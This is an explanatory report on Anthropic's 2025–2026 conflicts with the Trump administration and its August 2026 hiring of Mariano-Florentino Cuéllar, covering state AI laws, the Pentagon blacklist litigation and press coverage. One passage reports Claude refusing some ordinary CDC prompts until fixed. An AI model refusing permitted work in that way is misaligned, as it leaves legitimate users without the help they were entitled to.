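# Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration and its August 2026 appointment of a global affairs chief

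## Anthropic and the Trump administration before the appointment

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of artificial intelligence models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left the rival developer OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president, and others. On 4 August 2026 the company named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institution, until July 2026. Reuters reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei and would look for common ground with the Trump administration, which had taken two kinds of action against the company that year (Dastin, 2026,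 *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

One was a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier could expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration. It lets the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) exclude that supplier, and the press usually calls it "the blacklist". The Pentagon issued two against Anthropic under different statutes, the Section 3252 designation and the Section 4713 designation. Both came after the company refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

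The other was an export control, a rule on which goods or technologies may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This directive was separate from an older dispute over chip export controls, the US rules on selling advanced AI processors to China and other countries. In that dispute, Anthropic had asked the government to restrict other companies more tightly than the administration wanted.

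Cuéllar also came to the job from inside Anthropic's unusual governance. The company is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold it to that purpose. The Trust selects members of the board and advises the leadership, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and was one of its four members when he left to take the new post.

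### Stargate and the first months of 2025

Anthropic's friction with the administration predates both government actions and began mildly. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure. Speaking in Davos the next day, Amodei called it "a bit chaotic" and said it was unclear how much money the partners had committed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI’s ‘Stargate’ Venture Seems ‘Chaotic’* (2025). He was criticising a competitor's financing at least as much as a White House project. Elon Musk, then a Trump ally, said more bluntly that the partners did not have the money.

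In the rest of that interview, Amodei praised the administration's focus on energy and supported faster permits. Trump had just repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Amodei thought the order had been good but called its removal "not a big deal". In March Anthropic sent the White House science office six recommendations. Semafor used Trump's slogan "build, baby, build" to sum up the one on energy.

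Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view of AI rules at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Nover, 2025). He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic. Eight months later, White House officials made the same accusation against Anthropic by name.

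### State AI laws and the Biden hires

Anthropic's first serious conflict with the Trump administration was over who may regulate AI. The One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget legislation of 2025, at one stage included a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and Google pushed for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic worked against it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote no, and that White House staff working on AI had come to see it as an obstacle.

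Officials aired other complaints at a White House meeting, according to Albergotti's source. They objected that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration and was taking advice from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. Staff were also annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

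The complaint about hiring had some substance, at least in Buchanan's case. He was a main designer of the Biden rule that limited chip sales to the Gulf states. Trump had just reversed that policy, and Albergotti's source said Buchanan was opposing the new Gulf deal. An official trying to close the deal had reason to object, whatever Buchanan's party. The charge of partisanship was weaker, since Anthropic's policy staff also included people who had worked for Republicans. In August the company added a national security advisory council with members from both parties, including former Republican senator Roy Blunt.

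In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it, so opposition to the ban is poor evidence of hostility to Trump. But the White House still wanted a ban, and the two sides were at odds again within months because Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

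### The "regulatory capture" charge

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" that people must understand before they can tame it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg).

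Sacks used "regulatory capture" in a slightly different sense from the usual one, in which an industry gains control of the agency that polices it. He meant that an established developer can campaign for safety rules and end up with fewer competitors. Complying with a safety law requires spending on lawyers, tests and reports, and much of that cost is the same for small and large firms. A startup may not survive an expense that a company with billions in revenue can absorb.

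The administration had reasons beyond this suspicion. The White House argued that fifty sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). This worry had some basis, as Albergotti counted 600 state AI bills in the previous year, about 100 of which became law. Officials also saw private AI development as vital to national security, with China spending billions to subsidise its own industry and, according to the FBI, stealing American trade secrets. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) quoted Sacks calling China the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, objected on democratic grounds, accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

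Some of the conflict was political. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. But he denied singling Anthropic out. When a Bloomberg column suggested that the administration was targeting the company for its principles, he replied that Anthropic had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

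Clark called the attack "perplexing". Amodei (2025) responded more fully on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that the company had objected to a single provision of Trump's bill, because it would have blocked state action without creating a federal rule to replace it. He said he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws and had proposed such a standard months earlier, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. On startups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Anthropic had proposed in an early form. He argued that selling American chips to China was a far greater danger than one state law. He answered the charge of political bias by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an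 earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' models.

For SB 53, the revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about startups, but it does not address the patchwork of state laws, since an exemption in California does not bind other legislatures. Six hundred bills in a year is a lot to blame on one company, so "principally responsible" looks like an exaggeration. Both sides said they wanted some kind of federal policy. While Congress failed to pass one, Anthropic thought a narrow state law was better than none, and the White House would rather have had none.

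Both sides had interests at stake. 404 Media noted that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI makes AI companies look more valuable, but found the argument less convincing from people who had gained influence by working for the president. Axios raised a similar question about Anthropic, which was warning of AI's dangers while raising and spending billions to build it.

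Trump returned to the state laws on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he said he had already revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The stated concern was that some were too burdensome, ideologically biased or bad for American leadership, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order applied to the states generally and was not aimed at Anthropic, although SB 53 was the kind of law it targeted.

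### Claude inside the government

Federal agencies kept buying Claude during these conflicts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, arranged for agencies to have Claude for $1 for a year, a deal similar to those OpenAI and Google had. FedScoop reported that dozens of agencies had expressed interest in Claude. Sacks cited the White House's approval of the Claude app for government use as proof that he was not targeting the company.

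In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that by February 2026 the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He also wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories. Amodei had an obvious interest in stressing this, but the Pentagon agreement and the purchasing deal were the government's own decisions. The 2025 quarrel was mostly between Anthropic and the White House's AI policy staff, and it did not keep the company out of federal work. The February 2026 break was over the terms on which the military could use Claude, which it already relied on.

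### Chronology, January 2025 to August 2026

- 22 January 2025: Amodei calls Stargate "a bit chaotic".
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order to remove barriers to American AI leadership.
- 11 February 2025: Vance warns against excessive AI regulation in Paris.
- 30 May 2025: Semafor reports Anthropic's lobbying against the ban on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The Senate removes the ban, 99 to 1.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic the $200 million agreement.
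- 27 August 2025: Anthropic (2025) announces its bipartisan national security advisory council.
- 14 October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture".
- 21 October 2025: Amodei publishes his reply.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- 20 January 2026: Amodei calls selling advanced chips to China "crazy", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).
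- 21 January 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces Cuéllar's appointment to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- 26 February 2026: Amodei publishes a statement on the company's talks with the Pentagon.
- 27 February 2026: Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- 1 March 2026: Sacks revives the complaint about Biden hires, in a post that the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reproduces.
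- 9 March 2026: Anthropic's lawsuit over the Section 3252 designation begins in San Francisco.
- 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction in that case.
- 8 April 2026: The federal appeals court in Washington leaves the Section 4713 designation in force for the time being.
- 1 May 2026: The White House is moving towards readmitting Anthropic to government work, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).
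- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department issues the model export directive.
- 13 June 2026: Sacks says the administration acted "reluctantly", in a post that Reece (2026) quotes.
- 18 June 2026: Sacks is stepping back from daily involvement in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: Anthropic restores the two models.
- 4 August 2026: Anthropic names Cuéllar chief global affairs officer.

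## What the announcement and the news reports said about the appointment

### The announcement of 4 August

Anthropic was the first to report the appointment, in a post of about 500 words on its website. According to the post, Cuéllar is in charge of the company's "work on policy, strategic international engagement, and government relationships worldwide". Most of the post is a summary of his career and a prepared quotation each from him and Daniela Amodei. It does not mention Trump, the Pentagon, the lawsuits or export controls.

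The announcement comes closest to describing Cuéllar's diplomatic task in its last paragraph, where Anthropic says it expects him to steer its work with governments while "finding common cause with heads of state and policy leaders". That phrase includes Trump, but also every other head of state. Cuéllar himself refers to policymakers "in the US and around the world" and says democracies must set the terms on which AI advances. A White House that wants American leadership in AI could agree with that, but it would probably have been less pleased by his warning of "enormous risk and growing inequality" if humanity makes the wrong choices.

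Anthropic's silence about the disputes is weak evidence for or against the idea that it made the appointment to repair relations with the administration. The company was suing the government over the blacklist at the time, and few companies would mention a lawsuit while introducing the executive who has to work with the opposing party. The stated scope of the job is better evidence, because a post meant only to repair relations with one administration would not need global responsibilities. However, a broad title is easy to give and does not show how the executive will spend their time.

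The company also announced that Cuéllar had left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would choose a successor under its normal process. This was a bigger change of role than the brief notice suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and gives the Trust the power to elect and remove a class of directors who will make up most of the board. Within seven months, Cuéllar went from overseeing the company's leadership to working for its president, who also chairs the board. The first news reports treated this move as a biographical detail. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the Trust in October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

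### What Reuters added

Dastin covered the hire for Reuters the same day. A company spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei and described him as a consensus builder with wide government experience and expertise in AI. Dastin also wrote that the job would be at the San Francisco headquarters and would include relations with the US government and with the many countries where Anthropic is expanding. The location is only weak evidence that the job extended beyond Washington, since Cuéllar also holds a chair at nearby Stanford Law School.

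Dastin then wrote that Cuéllar "is tasked with finding common ground with" the Trump administration, which had blacklisted Anthropic and ordered controls on its AI. Dastin gave no source for this. The statement directly follows the spokesperson's description, so it may paraphrase something the spokesperson said. It may also be Dastin's reading of the announcement's phrase "common cause with heads of state" as applied to Trump, or what Dastin, as an experienced reporter, would expect of anyone who took over government relations at Anthropic in August 2026.

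The statement is almost certainly true in a weak sense. The head of government relations at an American company has to deal with the federal government, and Anthropic had obvious reasons to want better terms from the Trump administration. There is much less evidence for the stronger reading, that the company created the post or chose Cuéllar for this purpose, because it depends on one unattributed clause.

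Dastin noted in the same sentence that Cuéllar had been a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House. That fits poorly with the stronger reading, because White House officials had been complaining since 2025 about Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration, and a company mainly trying to regain their favour could have hired a Republican. Anthropic may have thought temperament mattered more than party, as "consensus builder" roughly implies.

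Dastin sought an outside opinion from Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass. Cass predicted that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" to the administration's positions and eager to find the root of any disagreement. He expected this approach to produce "good deliberative policymaking with the administration". Cass called Cuéllar a friend and said they had met several years earlier and begun holding bipartisan lunch discussions.

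Cass has dealt with Cuéllar in person for years, so his account is useful evidence of how Cuéllar behaves with conservatives. It is weak evidence of how the White House would respond, because Cass was speaking as a friend and gave no sign of knowing what officials thought of the hire. Dastin quoted nobody from the administration, so the article lacks its side of the relationship. Anthropic also declined to make Cuéllar available for an interview. Reuters took his quotes from the prepared statement, which other outlets also quoted over the following two days.

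### How other outlets used the story

Of eleven other outlets that carried the news between 4 and 6 August, seven relied on Reuters, so the coverage was narrower than the number of outlets suggests. The websites of the Italian magazine Internazionale, the American radio station 93.3 The Drive and the stock exchange operator Euronext published Dastin's article word for word. The Colombian newspaper La República published a Spanish translation, Reuters' *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026), whose headline omits the reference to Trump. The other three rewrote the story, and each changed its emphasis.

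The best known of the three is The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The Reuters headline said that Trump tensions "persist", and The Next Web, a technology news site, changed the verb to "escalate". Its article contains no new hostile step by either side. In the opening sentence relations "remain" strained, which matches Reuters, and the most recent development in the article is conciliatory. The government had lifted its ban on the two models after about three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to security commitments. "Persist" was the better word on 4 August. Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *Lutnick*, that by 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was calling the company "back on the right side".

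The Next Web also left out the spokesperson's phrase "consensus builder" and Dastin's sentence about common ground. It kept Cass's prediction and disclosed the friendship. Its article emphasizes the conflict more than Reuters did, but gives readers less reason to connect the conflict with the appointment, apart from the timing and Cuéllar's general responsibility for relations with Washington.

*Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* (2026), in the Indian magazine Business Today, credited Reuters but opened with the growing scrutiny of AI by governments worldwide. It mentioned a difficult relationship with the US government over national security, but not the Pentagon. Its most consequential change was to attribute an expectation to Anthropic. Dastin had written, without a source, that Cuéllar was "tasked with" finding common ground, while Business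 Today wrote that "Anthropic expects him to work with" the administration. A reader would take that as the company's stated position, but Business Today cited no statement from Anthropic beyond what Reuters had reported.

The Chinese financial portal CFi.CN condensed the same facts, without crediting anyone, in *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026; "Anthropic appoints former White House official to meet Trump's AI regulation challenge"). The article omits Cuéllar's years on the California Supreme Court and presents his time under Obama as his main qualification. It gave the most political account of the appointment, with no more evidence than Reuters had offered.

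Four outlets did not rely on Reuters, so their coverage is a better test of whether the link to Washington was one reporter's idea. At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog about the California Supreme Court, summarised the announcement and did not mention politics. Legaltech News' *Anthropic Hires Former CA Supreme Court Justice Tino Cuéllar* (2026) put the hire in the context of "national and international scrutiny" and a possible stock listing, but its summary did not single out Trump.

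The remaining two did make the connection. PYMNTS, a payments news site, drew on the press release for *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*, but added that the White House had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products a little over five months earlier. It also reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were due to meet White House officials on the day of the announcement to discuss voluntary federal cybersecurity assessments of advanced AI models. The administration was thus excluding Anthropic from government work while consulting it about AI security, and a head of government relations would have had plenty of work on both.

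The Daily Journal, California's legal newspaper, came closest to independent reporting. *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) stated that Cuéllar was joining while the company "faces two disputes" with the administration, over the supply-chain risk designation and the June order on foreign access to its models. The paper also obtained an email from Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice throughout Cuéllar's time on the court. She called him "a problem solver and a peace maker" who could "bring down the temperature in the room".

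Her assessment has much the same strengths and limits as Cass's. She has watched him work, but she likes him and describes only his manner with colleagues. Neither of them said why Anthropic created the post. The Daily Journal did not give a reason either, but it reported the hire alongside the disputes and left readers to draw any connection.

### Where each claim came from

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
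|---|---|---|
| Cuéllar leads policy, international engagement and government relations worldwide | Anthropic | First-hand, in the announcement |
| He reports to Daniela Amodei | Dastin | Attributed to a company spokesperson |
| He works from San Francisco | Dastin | No source given; The Next Web credits the spokesperson |
| He is a consensus builder | Dastin | Attributed to the spokesperson, in paraphrase |
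| His task is to find common ground with the Trump administration | Dastin | The reporter's own statement, no source given |
| Anthropic expects him to work with the administration | Business Today | A rewording of Dastin's statement |
| He will be open-minded to the administration's positions | Dastin | Attributed to Cass, a friend |
| He is a peace maker | Daily Journal | Attributed to Cantil-Sakauye, a former colleague |
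| Tensions "persist" | Reuters headline | Inference from the pending lawsuit and the June order |
| Tensions "escalate" | The Next Web headline | Inference, at odds with the article below it |
| The company faces two disputes with the administration | Daily Journal | The reporter's statement; court and government records can confirm it |
| Anthropic created the post because of the disputes | None of these outlets | An inference left to the reader |

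The last row is the most important. Reporters wrote that Anthropic was in conflict with the administration and that its new executive would have to deal with the administration. Both claims are sound, but they leave open whether the post would have existed without the conflict. Readers could easily conclude from the headlines that Anthropic hired a peacemaker because the government had punished it.

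### Which export dispute the reports meant

The Next Web referred to "export fights" in the summary above its article without saying which ones. The only export measure the article discusses is the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the phrase could mislead a reader who knew of Anthropic's older dispute over chip sales to China.

Reuters was more precise from the start, reporting that a directive temporarily banned Anthropic from selling the two models to foreigners. The Daily Journal described the same order as a restriction on foreign nationals' access. Business Today was slightly less precise, referring to customers outside the United States, which would leave out foreigners living in the country. PYMNTS did not mention the order. Neither these reports nor Anthropic's announcement mentioned chips.

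No outlet reported that Anthropic had hired Cuéllar to help it argue for stricter controls on chip exports, though anyone who took "export fights" to mean fights over chips would conclude that.

### Other reasons for the new post

Cuéllar's planned departure from the Carnegie Endowment explains the timing of his appointment at least as well as anything that happened in Washington. When Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust on 21 January 2026, it said he already planned to leave Carnegie in July. That was five weeks before Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology and almost five months before the order on its models. Cuéllar left in July, and Anthropic announced his new job in the first week of August. His departure does not explain why Anthropic wanted a chief global affairs officer, and the company may well have decided it wanted one only after the spring's disputes.

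Expansion abroad is the explanation closest to the company's own account. When Anthropic appointed Chris Ciauri to run its international business in 2025, it reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and that use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from $87 million at the start of 2024 to more than $5 billion by August 2025. A company growing that fast has to deal with regulators in many countries at once. Consumer use is only a rough measure of how much government work the company faces, but the figures make a worldwide policy post look like an ordinary need.

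Cuéllar was also one of several senior people to take government-facing jobs at the company in 2026. Jeffrey Bleich stepped down as general counsel to become an international special envoy, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* described his new role as coordinating with international governments. Teresa Carlson, former president of the General Catalyst Institute, joined as global head of public sector, Pond (2026) reported in the August issue of AI Magazine.

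With these moves, Anthropic seems to have been building a department more than reacting to a single quarrel. Bleich's job as envoy to foreign governments is harder to interpret. It could free Cuéllar to concentrate on Washington, or it could mean that the foreign work had outgrown one person. Cuéllar's public image has been tied more to the foreign work. *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts* (Pho, 2026), a September profile in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, presented him as the company's "global face".

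Anthropic was also late in creating such a post. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta each had a chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane and Joel Kaplan, and Kent Walker ran global affairs at Google. PYMNTS listed the same three companies alongside Anthropic for the White House meeting. Since most developers of that size already had an equivalent executive, the choice of person is more informative than the creation of the post. Meta promoted Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, in the month Trump returned to office, and many observers took it as a gesture towards the new president. Anthropic's choice of a former Obama aide is hard to read that way.

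Of the explanations for the appointment, the possible stock listing is the hardest to separate from Anthropic's conflict with the administration. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. It appointed Cuéllar two months later. Companies preparing to list often fill gaps in their senior management, and Legaltech News linked the hire to the possible listing.

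But many of the risks to investors came from Washington. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) included the unresolved Pentagon dispute and a pending executive order on AI. By October, the prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, warned that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) listed the Pentagon among the risks in the filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted another warning, that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

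Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from later lawsuits, and they tend to include every danger they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about policy changes. Anthropic's warnings were less hypothetical than most, because the government had already blacklisted it and restricted its products that year. The listing therefore gave the company a financial reason to want calmer relations with Washington, and it could have hired Cuéllar both to prepare for the listing and to deal with Trump.

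Some of the company's political work extends beyond the current administration. In October it began a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates "in both parties" on AI policy before the 2028 election, according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). Trump cannot run in that election, and the winner will take office in January 2029.

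## What the court records show about the Pentagon blacklist

In August 2026, reporters used "the blacklist" to refer to several government actions, including Trump's order to federal agencies, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the two supply-chain risk designations. By the day Anthropic hired Cuéllar, a judge had blocked all of these actions except the Section 4713 designation.

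The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, and her account leans in the company's favor, but it relies largely on facts the government did not dispute, including the Pentagon's own emails and memoranda.

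### The contract and the two usage limits

Military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million, though press reports usually give that maximum as its value.

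Anthropic's terms for secret Pentagon work were looser than its ordinary ones and permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always included limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon therefore cleared Anthropic for secret work under the same limits that it cited in March 2026 as part of a national security threat.

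Both limits existed only as contract terms. Once Anthropic had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it could not read prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not stop an answer. If an officer had broken the terms by using Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

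Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will refuse before anyone installs it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly, but Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or even careless. The incident still shows that Anthropic's restrictions can affect a government user without anyone at the company interfering.

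### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two usage limits. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Lin described these private talks as consistently respectful.

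Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing laws. If he was right, a promise to follow the law would not protect people where no law applies. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

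Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He was not singling out Anthropic then, though it was the supplier that refused.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on 24 February. Sarah Heck, by then the company's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not call Claude unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it missed the deadline, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct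 private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

Lin considered these threats inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other treated it as indispensable. A tough negotiator might make both threats because both would hurt. That might explain Hegseth's behaviour, but it does not help his legal position, because Congress created the designations to deal with risky suppliers, not for leverage in contract talks.

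### The posts of 27 February and the March paperwork

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "woke" company trying to strong-arm the military. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude had six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He announced the supply-chain risk designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the order barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power and argued that he could not have meant it, but he never withdrew the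 order.

Agencies started to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury followed on Monday. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government offered nothing to rebut this estimate.

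The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only after these announcements. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said he thought they were "very close".

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. It also objected to the company's usage limits and to what Michael called its demand for an approval role in operations. Michael wrote that the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The sentence about the press became the most damaging one for the government.

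The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The San Francisco court dates that order to 5 March and the D.C. Circuit to 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

### Two statutes and two courts

Section 3252 dates from a 2010 defence bill. Congress was worried that foreign intelligence services and other hostile groups could reach military systems through the global trade in information technology. The law defines this risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. The secretary may exclude a supplier that poses such a risk, but only from work involving those sensitive systems. The law does not let him keep the supplier out of other agencies or make contractors stop dealing with it altogether.

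He must also consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which measures he considered. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress assigned no special court to these cases, so Anthropic could sue in an ordinary federal district court.

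Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers danger from "any person", not only an adversary, including the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. The government normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can act first in urgent cases. Judicial review also differs in that an excluded company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit directly, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

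Anthropic filed in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because even a complete victory in one court would have left one of the two designations standing. The Washington case covered the Section 4713 designation.

### The two cases up to 4 August

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction restored the situation as of 27 February, before the posts. It did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, and officials could still lawfully switch to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not seek an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

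Anthropic fared much worse in the D.C. Circuit, where Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* contrasted this four-page ruling with Lin's 43 pages. The appeals ruling was shorter partly because the judges had yet to rule on the merits and were deciding who should bear the harm in the meantime.

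Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the result "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The result was less drastic for contractors than Hegseth's post. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the surviving label stopped them from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, but they could still use Claude for other work.

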